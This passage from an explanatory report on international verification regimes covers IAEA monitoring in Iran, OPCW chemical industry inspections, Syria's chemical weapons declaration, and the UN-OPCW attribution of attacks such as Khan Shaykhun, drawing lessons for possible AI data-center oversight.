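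Iran's concern about security is more serious. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that even discussions about monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. The IAEA's Statute and agreements require this confidentiality, but a declaration of where the surviving uranium is would be valuable to anyone planning to bomb it. Iran also knew that American intelligence had hidden listening devices in UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq. A register of AI data centers would create a similar danger, because a government could use it to choose targets for sabotage.

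Under the model agreement, if a state concludes that "unusual circumstances" require longer limits on access, it and the IAEA must promptly work out how the agency can still do its job. Iran therefore had grounds to ask for restricted routes, delayed visits or tighter handling of information, but not to suspend the agreement. Grossi similarly wrote in February 2026 that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. The Cairo arrangement took account of Iran's concerns while keeping to the agreement, but Iran never carried it out.

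Iranian officials also say that the Board's findings helped the countries that attacked Iran. The timing lends this charge some support, because Israel attacked a day after the Board found Iran in breach, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). A campaign on that scale takes far more than a day to prepare, so the timing doesn't show that the finding caused the attack. But the finding did give Israel and its supporters an official document to cite.

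Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This cannot be true of the June 2025 finding, which came before the attacks and concerned failures going back to 2019. The claim is more plausible for the June 2026 finding, since inspectors would probably still have been visiting Natanz and Fordow without the attacks.

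Iran also faults the IAEA for not condemning the attacks. On the day they began, Grossi told the Board that nuclear facilities must not be attacked under any circumstances, and recalled resolutions that treat attacks on peaceful facilities as violations of international law. He did not formally condemn Israel or the United States. The IAEA needs American funding and Iran's permission to inspect, so it would have found it hard to satisfy either government.

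Russia and China could not block the Board's resolutions, so the voting rules protected the agency from great-power pressure as intended. But no voting rule protects an inspectorate against a member that bombs the sites it inspects. The IAEA halted its inspections when Israel began bombing in June 2025, nine days before the United States joined the attacks, and again when both countries attacked in February 2026, two days after Grossi had advised American and Iranian negotiators.

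### What the IAEA still has

Even without entry, the IAEA has a baseline. It knows how much uranium Iran had at each enrichment level in June 2025, and it has a list of 22 declared nuclear facilities and one smaller location. If Iran reports only 300 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, inspectors can ask about the other 140.9 kilograms. They may never get a complete answer, because bombs could have destroyed or buried some of the uranium. They would then face the same problem UNMOVIC had with weapons Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. The IAEA's baseline for centrifuges is much older, and it has none for the Isfahan plant.

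The agency also keeps its legal claim to inspect. The safeguards agreement does not need annual renewal, so neither Russia nor the United States can end it with a veto. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed. Iran could still leave the NPT on three months' notice, as North Korea did, but President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that it would not leave over the return of UN sanctions.

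Finally, the IAEA can keep telling governments what it doesn't know. Grossi reports to the Board every quarter, and the Board often makes the reports public within days. Outside analysts, such as the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), can then use them to describe the "near-total" loss of monitoring in detail. The UN's disputed sanctions panel on Iran, by contrast, is not operating. In its November report, the IAEA said it was ready to return at short notice and asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors start again.

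## The OPCW's inspections of chemical plants and of Syria's declared arsenal

In Iran, the IAEA knew roughly how much uranium it was looking for but could not get to it. In Syria, by contrast, OPCW inspectors oversaw the destruction of every chemical weapon the government had declared, but the declaration was incomplete. Most of the OPCW's routine inspections take place elsewhere, at ordinary chemical companies with trade secrets to protect.

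### Which plants a state must declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans all toxic chemicals except those held for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or research, in amounts that fit the purpose. Inspectors could not watch every toxic chemical, so the treaty puts the most important ones on three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers sarin, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

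States must also declare many plants that make unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because equipment for making pesticides, for example, might also be able to make nerve agents. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

| Chemicals | Example | Annual amount that requires a declaration | Annual amount that allows inspection | Minimum notice | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
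| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most, 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled | 10 tonnes for most, 10 kilograms for the most tightly controlled | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many pesticides and solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

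Chlorine is on none of the lists and isn't organic, so its makers don't have to declare it, although using it as a weapon is illegal. Sellström notes that most of the chemical attacks the OPCW reported in Syria from 2014 onward involved chlorine.

### How the OPCW selects sites

Governments collect production figures from companies and send them to the OPCW every year. Roughly 5,000 sites worldwide are large enough to inspect. The OPCW visits Schedule 2 sites according to the risk they pose. For the other two groups, a computer program draws sites at random, giving more weight to some kinds of plant and spreading the inspections among countries.

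The treaty also limits how many inspections of these two groups a country can receive in a year:

Maximum inspections = 3 + 5 percent of the country's declared sites, but never more than 20

A country with 100 declared sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 would receive up to 53, but the upper limit is 20, so an average site there could go 50 years between visits. The limit protects the countries with the largest chemical industries from frequent inspection.

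The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. It planned 200 a year in 2024 and 2025, 130 of them at plants making unlisted chemicals, and India (2025) urged it to return to 241. Member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW (2025). At 210 a year, inspectors would need about 24 years to visit every site once.

The OPCW's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. The total is less than a fifth of the IAEA's regular budget. The organization has roughly 500 staff, about a hundred of them inspectors. When member states adopted the budget in November 2025, 32 of them were behind on their dues.

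### What inspectors do at a plant

The OPCW notifies the government, which alerts the company. When the inspectors arrive, plant managers brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the chemicals and the safety rules. The team then walks through the plant, comparing the reactors, pipes and storage tanks with the declaration. Inspectors may also question staff and look at production records, but at plants outside Schedule 2 they need the host's agreement to see the records.

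At a Schedule 2 plant, the team checks whether the declared quantities are plausible and whether anyone has diverted the chemicals to a forbidden use. At all plants, it looks for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. If the team wants a sample, plant employees normally take it while the inspectors watch, and the team can analyze it on site with portable equipment. Within a day of finishing, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the hosts. The government can add comments to the final report.

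### How the rules protect trade secrets

The treaty's confidentiality annex allows a government to take any measures it considers necessary to protect secrets, provided it still demonstrates compliance. The government can tell inspectors which equipment, documents or areas are sensitive and unrelated to their task.

Under the treaty's rules on managed access, meaning entry under agreed limits, hosts can, for example, remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them, or in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room. If they hold something back, they must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concerns in another way.

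Chemical analysis can also be restricted, because a sample from a factory might reveal a valuable recipe. Inspectors can run their instrument in a "blinded" mode that compares the sample with an OPCW database and displays only chemicals relevant to the treaty. This protects the recipe, but the inspectors can miss a weapon that isn't in the database. Member states did not add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 until 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

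OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The organization classifies the information it receives at three levels, and a special commission can hear disputes between member states and the OPCW over leaks. These protections work largely because the inspectors only have to answer a narrow question, whereas inspectors in an AI data center might have to ask what a company's most valuable computers were doing.

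### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but the treaty also lets a member state demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

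The inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry. It can then dispute the boundaries of the site, but must let inspectors inside the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival. Even with the minimum notice, up to five days can therefore pass between the warning and the inspection. Managed access applies, and the government can also take account of its constitutional protections for property and against searches.

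No state has made such a demand since the treaty took effect. One reason is that the accusing government must name a place and explain its suspicion, which could expose an informant or a surveillance method. Five days is also enough time to move munitions elsewhere, though not always enough to remove chemical traces. If inspectors then found nothing, the accused government would look innocent and its accuser careless or dishonest. The accused government could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military laboratories.

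Governments have had less confrontational options. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the poison from samples taken in England, but it did not demand an inspection in Russia. The OPCW still trains for such inspections, but the procedure has probably become harder to use with each year of disuse, because the first request would be a remarkable accusation.

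OPCW staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves, so a government has to be willing to make the accusation. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Director General requested the special inspection in North Korea in 1993.

### The seven-year limit on staff

The OPCW describes itself as a non-career organization and normally limits its professional staff, including inspectors, to seven years of service. The rule brings in people with recent experience and opens posts to more nationalities. Member states have sometimes allowed exceptions for scarce skills.

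If everyone stayed the full seven years and joined at an even rate, about one in seven would leave each year, and the average employee would have three and a half years' experience. An inspector hired in 2013 to work on Syria would normally have left by the end of 2020, when most of the questions about Syria's declaration were still open. The world's last declared stockpile was destroyed in July 2023, so by the early 2030s the OPCW could have few inspectors who have watched a large arsenal being destroyed.

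Seven years of service is still far longer than the one-year contracts of a sanctions panel, and the OPCW keeps its files and laboratory methods when people leave. It has also tried to pass on unwritten knowledge. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) describes new training in investigation, revised job descriptions and the use of its technology center to prepare staff for different kinds of missions. Sellström had recommended recruiting more people with experience in forensics and criminal investigation.

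The IAEA also employs most professional staff on fixed-term contracts and normally expects them to leave after about seven years. But it can keep people longer, and has done so with some safeguards inspectors.

### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, killed an estimated 1,400 people. According to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month under pressure from Russia and the United States, which was threatening airstrikes.

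OPCW staff helped the Syrian government prepare its declaration, which it submitted on 23 October 2013. The OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) records that Syria declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The owner is normally responsible for destroying them, but Syria said it could not. The OPCW and the UN set up a joint mission, and other countries provided ships and port facilities to take the chemicals abroad. The last shipment left on 22 June 2014, eight days before the deadline for destroying everything.

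The mission took about eight months to remove Syria's large declared chemical arsenal while the country was at war. The OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared chemical weapons by January 2016 and of all 27 declared production facilities by July 2018. Syria had good reason to cooperate while American airstrikes were a possibility, and both Russia and the United States wanted the operation to succeed.

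### A decade of questions

Several governments doubted that Syria had declared everything. In April 2014 the OPCW's Director-General created a group of experts, the Declaration Assessment Team, to check.

The team asked Syria for original documents, such as production records, and Syria often replied that they did not exist or that it could not obtain them. The experts tried to reconstruct the program by interviewing people who had worked on it, visiting sites and taking samples. Syrian officials were present at all the interviews, so witnesses had to speak in front of the government they might incriminate. Officials were also present whenever the team took samples, and the team gave them copies of its recordings, photographs and laboratory results, so the government could see how much the inspectors knew.

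Syria amended its declaration 17 times. It added a production facility, four research and development facilities, research on five more chemical warfare agents, and details of weapons tests. It also declared or acknowledged several thousand more munitions. Inspectors found undeclared equipment at several sites.

In late 2020, inspectors also sampled several large containers and found a warfare agent that Syria had never declared making. The OPCW judged Syria's explanation insufficient, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021).

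The team held its twenty-fourth round of consultations in February 2021. The twenty-fifth never took place because Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert and made financial and other demands. The expert probably knew the case better than most of the team. In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization, but Syria still did not resume the talks. A smaller team made two limited visits in 2023.

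By September 2023 the team had raised 24 issues and resolved four. The OPCW still could not verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of warfare agents and their ingredients, or to several thousand large munitions. It had also cut its spending on Syria by almost 60 percent over five years and no longer kept staff permanently in Damascus.

### After the government fell

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus, and inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

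Interviews with former weapons experts supported the OPCW's view that Assad's government had hidden part of the program. Inspectors found warfare agents in decaying, buried barrels. In early 2026 the new authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents, three of which held more than 7,500 pages. By June they had provided over 60,000 pages and facilitated 32 visits, Syria's UN ambassador said in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

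The search met setbacks even with a cooperative government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW withdrew its staff on 17 March 2026 because of the regional war that began with the attack on Iran.

In early May inspectors visited several high-priority sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. Later that month the OPCW reported that they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said that there were more than 70 bombs and rockets and that the finds included ingredients for sarin, according to a Reuters report quoted in Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026).

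Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two sites where it was storing the finds. In August OPCW inspectors checked the inventory against the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that this was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

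The bombs were in Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemical weapons, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The US representative also described the bombs as empty. In November, Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

### What the questioning got right and what it missed

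Arias said the May discoveries confirmed what his staff had maintained since 2014, that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead them. The OPCW had refused for more than a decade to call the declaration complete. UNSCOM, by contrast, had issued favorable findings about Iraq that it later had to withdraw.

Russia has criticized that persistence. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that the case could have ended much earlier if the OPCW's staff had acted in good faith. But if the OPCW had closed the case earlier, it would have accepted a declaration that left out weapons and a production facility.

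Inspectors have recovered dozens of munitions, many of them empty, but have not accounted for the several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients. This doesn't prove that Syria kept them, since Iraq's records also had large gaps and it turned out to have no stockpiles. The case against Syria was stronger because inspectors had found chemical traces that its declaration could not explain, and sarin attacks had continued after it claimed to have given up its arsenal.

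The questioning could show that the declaration was false, but it did not lead inspectors to the hidden bombs. A challenge inspection would have let them into undeclared sites, but a member state had to choose the location and make the accusation, and none did. Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Arab News that a decade of sanctions and strikes had not brought the weapons into the open, whereas "a change of government did". He thinks the new government cooperates because it wants sanctions relief and normal relations with other countries.

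The OPCW also rewarded Syria's new government for helping inspectors. In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, on a proposal co-sponsored by 67 states, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) notes that Syria had not fully met the condition set in 2021, since 19 of what had become 26 issues were still unresolved. In November 2025, however, member states had allowed the Council to consider partial progress.

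Some of the remaining questions may never be answered. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. Katoub says the airstrikes have complicated the search. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) cites an interview in which he said he did not believe Syria would ever be able to produce a completely accurate declaration.

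## The Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria, 2015 to 2017

While OPCW experts questioned Syria about the weapons it had declared, chemical attacks in the country continued. The OPCW could establish whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to say who had carried it out. In 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a temporary body of the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. It blamed Syria's government for four attacks and the jihadist group Islamic State for two before Russia vetoed its renewal.

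### Why the Fact-Finding Mission could not name a culprit

The OPCW's Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) in 2014, after reports of chlorine attacks in Syria. The OPCW and the Syrian government agreed on its terms in an exchange of letters that May (OPCW, 2017). The FFM could establish the facts of an alleged attack, but its mandate did not include identifying who was responsible. That limit suited the Syrian government, which was a suspect.

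Attribution also requires different evidence. A victim's blood can show exposure to sarin but not who released it. To identify who did, investigators have to learn what carried the chemical, where it came from and who was in a position to use it.

### Resolution 2235

On 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2235 (2015)*, a joint initiative of Russia and the United States, to fill the gap. The resolution set up a mechanism to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", the people, groups or governments involved in chemical attacks in Syria. The mechanism could assign blame only for incidents that the FFM had found involved, or probably involved, chemical weapons. The FFM had to share all its evidence with the mechanism. The mandate lasted one year, and the Council could extend it.

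A three-member Leadership Panel ran the mechanism. In 2017 Edmond Mulet, a Guatemalan diplomat, headed the panel, and his deputies, Judy Cheng-Hopkins and Stefan Mogl, divided the investigative and political work. Investigators worked from The Hague, where the OPCW has its headquarters. A political office in New York dealt with governments and had a liaison officer in Damascus. Another New York office handled planning and logistics.

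The resolution required the government and all other parties in Syria to give the mechanism access to any place, person or material it had reasonable grounds to consider relevant, even in areas outside government control. But the mechanism had no judicial powers, so it could not compel anyone to hand over documents or answer questions. It also had no way to protect witnesses. Mulet told the Council that Syria cooperated fully in 2017, but Syria had still not handed over the results of an internal inquiry, announced in October 2016, into flight plans and air operations, and the mechanism could only note this in its reports.

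The short mandate also delayed the mechanism's work. The Council took weeks to agree on a renewal in late 2016. Many experienced staff left, and the mechanism could not operate for about six months, as Uruguay's representative recalled in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Its investigation of a mustard gas attack in September 2016 began only on 25 May 2017.

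### The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun

On the morning of 4 April 2017, sarin killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in northwestern Syria held by armed groups opposed to the government. At least 200 others survived serious exposure. On 7 April the United States attacked the Syrian airbase at Al-Shayrat, saying that the aircraft responsible had flown from there.

An FFM team set out within a day for a neighboring country where hospitals were treating some of the victims. It watched the autopsies of three people, all of whom had died from exposure to sarin or a similar substance. It also watched hospital staff draw blood from ten patients, seven of whom tested positive. Medics inside Syria supplied more samples, which the FFM could not fully trace. For two people, it could compare DNA from those samples with blood drawn in its presence, and both matched.

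In late June the FFM concluded that someone had used sarin as a weapon, probably releasing it at a crater in a road in the north of the town. The mechanism then took over the case and interviewed 17 more witnesses, including residents, doctors, rescue workers, rebel commanders, Syrian officials and staff from the airbase.

### From eight scenarios to one

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) lists eight ways the sarin might have been released, including some that governments had proposed. Investigators focused on three: an aircraft could have dropped a sarin bomb, someone could have set off a container of sarin on the road to frame the government, or an air strike could have hit a rebel chemical store.

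The investigators found little evidence of a chemical store. A bomb had apparently damaged a house that an armed group reportedly used for storage, but samples the Syrian government took there contained no sarin. A supposed ammunition depot on the edge of town appeared to be a medical post where rescuers had treated victims.

Two witnesses had filmed explosions over the town from different angles. Forensic institutes confirmed that the videos were unaltered and dated them to between 6:42 and 6:52 that morning. Both videos recorded the sound of an aircraft. None of the four plumes they show rose from the crater, so the footage shows an air raid at the right time but not the sarin bomb. It contradicts the government's public statement that it bombed the town only around noon. An air force representative later told the mechanism that no Syrian aircraft had attacked Khan Shaykhun that day.

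The crater was better evidence of how the sarin had arrived. It did not appear in satellite images from 3 April, and a witness photographed it the next morning. It was about 1.5 meters wide and half a meter deep, with a piece of metal buried in it. The government argued that someone had exploded a 25-liter container of sarin on the road with up to 10 kilograms of explosive. Independent experts replied that such a blast would have done much more damage. A metal cabinet a few meters away had no significant holes, and the metal in the crater was too large and buried too deep to fit the government's explanation. The experts thought a heavy, thin-walled bomb with a small explosive charge was the most likely cause, though they did not completely rule out a device on the ground.

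Another argument for a bomb is less convincing. Traces of sarin remained at the site ten days later, which the mechanism took to mean that a large amount had reached the ground. It estimated that a bomb would hold 150 to 250 liters and leave 10 to 15 percent of that on the ground:

150 × 0.10 = 15 liters

250 × 0.15 = 37.5 liters

The mechanism said this was more than a 25-liter container would leave. But if more than 60 percent of the container's contents had stayed on the ground, the total would have exceeded the low estimate for a bomb. The mechanism's modelers expected a charge on the ground to leave a larger share of its sarin there than a bomb would.

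The Leadership Panel said it was "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack. It did not identify who had ordered or carried it out, and Mulet told the Council that the panel could not establish for certain which type of aircraft was involved or whether it had flown from Al-Shayrat.

### Matching the sarin to Syria's stock

The most original part of the investigation was a laboratory study of the sarin's ingredients. The sarin used in Khan Shaykhun was "binary", made by combining the chemical DF with the alcohol isopropanol. Impurities from making DF carry over into the sarin, so chemists can compare the impurities in sarin with those in a particular batch of DF.

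They could make this comparison because the OPCW had kept samples of Syria's DF while removing the country's declared stockpile in 2014, before the rest was destroyed. The mechanism had a laboratory from the OPCW's network analyze five of these samples and compared the results with the FFM's analyses of samples from in and around the crater.

All five DF samples and the samples from Khan Shaykhun contained hexafluorophosphate. Experiments showed that this impurity forms when DF is made with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas, but not with another common ingredient. Distillation does not remove the impurity. Two of the DF samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When chemists made sarin from DF containing phosphorus oxychloride, they got two more groups of by-products, isopropyl phosphates and isopropyl phosphorofluoridates. The samples from Khan Shaykhun contained both.

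The Leadership Panel concluded that the DF had very likely come from Syria's original stock. It stressed that this finding concerned only the origin of the chemical, not who had released it.

Russia and Syria replied that another government could have copied the Syrian recipe, which Syria had described to the OPCW in 2013, or kept some of the DF that the United States took aboard a ship to destroy. Mulet answered that even someone who knew the exact composition would find it very difficult to reproduce the same mix of impurities. The production method also suggested that the DF came from a chemical plant rather than a makeshift workshop. But the mechanism's report describes no tests on DF from other countries, so its statement that the markers are "believed to be unique" to Syria rests more on chemical reasoning than on a broad comparison. Neither Russia nor Syria offered evidence that anyone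 had copied the recipe or kept the DF.

The study also shows how much the temporary mechanism depended on the OPCW, a permanent organization. Without the OPCW's samples, laboratories and records, the mechanism would have had nothing from Syria's stockpile to compare with the sarin.

### Russia's objections

The Russian Federation (2017) complained mainly that neither the FFM nor the mechanism had visited Khan Shaykhun. It set out its case in a letter of 31 October, and its representative expanded on it in the Council a week later. The Leadership Panel agreed that a visit would have been useful but judged the danger too great. The Nusra Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist organization, controlled the town, and air strikes and shelling continued. A visit could also have exposed witnesses, and by then somebody had disturbed the crater and filled it with concrete.

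Russia said that UN security officials had reached an agreement with the local armed groups. According to the UN record of the meeting, Mulet said those officials had warned that any such arrangement would still leave some risk. By October, when the mechanism got this advice, a visit could have added little, though one in the first days after the attack might have recovered the bomb's missing tail fin. The objection therefore fairly describes what the investigation lacked, and Egypt, which voted to extend the mechanism, also wanted it to visit sites. But a visit mattered less for proving that someone had used sarin, because the Syrian government's own samples from the crater contained it.

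The mechanism visited Al-Shayrat from 8 to 10 October 2017. Its team checked logbooks, interviewed staff and photographed munitions, but took no samples. The Leadership Panel explained that the base covers about 10 square kilometers, so investigators had little chance of finding traces of a single sarin bomb without knowing where to look. Russia replied that the OPCW already knew where Syria had once stored chemical weapons at the base. Russia also said the mechanism had cited a lack of experts and equipment, but that reason does not appear in the report.

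Russia's criticism about the storage site was reasonable, and the team could easily have taken samples there during its visit. But the results might have been inconclusive. A negative sample six months after the attack would not have cleared the air force, and investigators could have had trouble telling whether a trace came from 2017 or from the weapons Syria had declared in 2013.

Russia also objected that investigators lacked a chain of custody, an unbroken record of control over the evidence from the moment of collection. The first soil samples that the FFM received came from the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service in opposition areas that Russia accused of links to the Nusra Front. The FFM acknowledged that it could not verify the samples' full history. But the Syrian government had obtained its own samples through an unnamed volunteer, and the OPCW laboratory found sarin in those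 too, along with by-products from both of the groups linked to phosphorus oxychloride. Russia's criticism is stronger for a metal filler cap, apparently from a Syrian chemical bomb, that unidentified people had removed from the crater. The mechanism said that the gap in custody reduced the value of such fragments.

Russia dismissed many witnesses as unidentified or partisan. The mechanism withheld witnesses' names to protect them and looked for support for their accounts in videos, satellite images and expert analysis. It also interviewed people on the government's side. One witness said no aircraft had appeared until about 11:00, but several others had seen or heard aircraft early that morning.

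Medical records showed that 57 of 247 patients were admitted before the attack. Other entries put patients in a hospital 125 kilometers away at 7:00. Russia said there were too many discrepancies to blame on careless record-keeping and suggested that someone had staged the attack. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism disclosed the discrepancies but did not investigate them, and said it could not tell whether they came from staging or confusion. It should have investigated, since hospital staff might have been able to explain how they recorded the times. The discrepancies do not explain the sarin in the blood samples that the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission watched hospital staff collect.

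Russia's most technical objection was about the aircraft. Syrian logbooks showed flights at the relevant time, but to other targets. One pilot said he had flown no closer to Khan Shaykhun than 7 to 9 kilometers, and a map that the mechanism obtained showed an aircraft about 5 kilometers away. A weapons expert told the mechanism that a bomb could reach the town from those distances, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path.

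A rough calculation supports the expert on distance. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released at 4,000 meters takes about 29 seconds to fall, and if the aircraft is flying level at 250 meters per second, the bomb travels about 7 kilometers forward. But the bomb must also be released in the direction of its target, and Russia said the aircraft had flown parallel to the town. The mechanism described the route on its map as a loop, so the aircraft's direction would have kept changing. It published no calculation showing a suitable release point, so this part of its case remained incomplete.

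### Three vetoes

On 24 October 2017, two days before the Secretary-General sent the Khan Shaykhun report to the Council, the United States asked the Council to renew the mechanism for a year. Russia proposed postponing the meeting until 7 November so that members could read the report first. The Council rejected the proposal by 8 votes to 4, with three abstentions, and Russia then vetoed the renewal.

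| Date in 2017 | Draft | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One-year renewal, proposed by the United States | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | One-year renewal, proposed by the United States | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 17 November | One-month extension, proposed by Japan | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |

Russia cast its veto before anyone on the Council had received the report, so its objections to the report cannot explain the veto. Its wish to see the report before voting was reasonable in itself, since the mandate had more than three weeks left. Supporters of an early vote wanted to keep the staff from leaving again.

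On 16 November the Council also considered a rival Russian draft for a one-year renewal. Russia withdrew it after losing a procedural vote on which draft to take up first, according to the Russian news agency TASS. Bolivia then put the Russian draft to a vote. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* reported four votes in favor, seven against and four abstentions, so the draft failed for lack of support, without a veto.

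The next day, Japan proposed extending the mechanism for a month while the Secretary-General suggested changes to its structure and methods. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said part of the text was almost identical to language in Russia's draft. Russia vetoed this brief extension, and that is hard to reconcile with its stated aim of improving the mechanism. The mandate expired that night. Ukraine's representative had warned in the debate that members would have to start again "from scratch", according to the United Nations record.

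Russia had voted to renew the mechanism in 2016, after its investigators had blamed Syria's government for chlorine attacks, so a finding against its ally did not always lead Russia to use its veto. The sarin case may have been more damaging because it implied that Syria had kept part of the arsenal that Russia had helped persuade it to give up. Russia closed the North Korea panel in the same way in 2024, by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

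### The six attributions

The mechanism had attributed six attacks by the time it closed. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*, from a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists them:

| Place | Date | Chemical | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
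| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

The Umm Hawsh case depended mostly on geography. Experts estimated that the makeshift mortar shells could travel only 1 to 2 kilometers and had come from the east or southeast. Islamic State fighters held that side of the village, and the only other force in range was the one defending it. Russia called the reasoning amateurish and said it rested only on the lack of evidence that other groups had used mustard gas before. That was one of the mechanism's reasons, but Russia left out the range and direction of the shells.

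Sweden's representative said in October 2017 that about 60 alleged chemical attacks were still open. In early November the FFM reported that someone had more than likely used sarin in Latamenah on 30 March, five days before Khan Shaykhun. The mechanism closed before it could investigate that attack, which was left to the attribution team that the OPCW created the following year.

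## The OPCW's own attribution team, 2018 to 2026

After the Joint Investigative Mechanism closed in November 2017, the FFM could still confirm chemical attacks in Syria, but no international body had a mandate to say who had carried them out. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave that job to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Its new team has since attributed seven attacks, six to Syria's government and one to Islamic State.

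### The vote of June 2018

According to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018), Russia had vetoed several attempts in the Security Council to restart attribution. Eleven countries, including Britain, France and the United States, therefore asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, in which every OPCW member has one vote. A special session needs the support of a third of the members, and more than 64 of the 193 backed this one.

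The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that 152 countries attended. Britain proposed the decision, with 30 co-sponsors. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each offered an amendment, but none won more than 23 votes. The Conference then adopted the decision by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. China, India, Russia and South Africa voted against it.

Decisions of substance in the Conference need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes:

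82 ÷ (82 + 24) = 77 percent

If abstentions had counted, the share in favor would have been 82 out of 132, or 62 percent, and the proposal would have failed. The rule let governments that did not want to choose between Russia and the West abstain without counting against the proposal.

The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructed the organization's staff to "identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered attacks that the FFM had found certain or likely and that the earlier mechanism had not reported on. It also allowed any member investigating a chemical attack on its own territory to ask the OPCW for help identifying the culprits. Outside Syria, the OPCW needs an invitation from the country where the attack took place.

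### Attempts to stop the money

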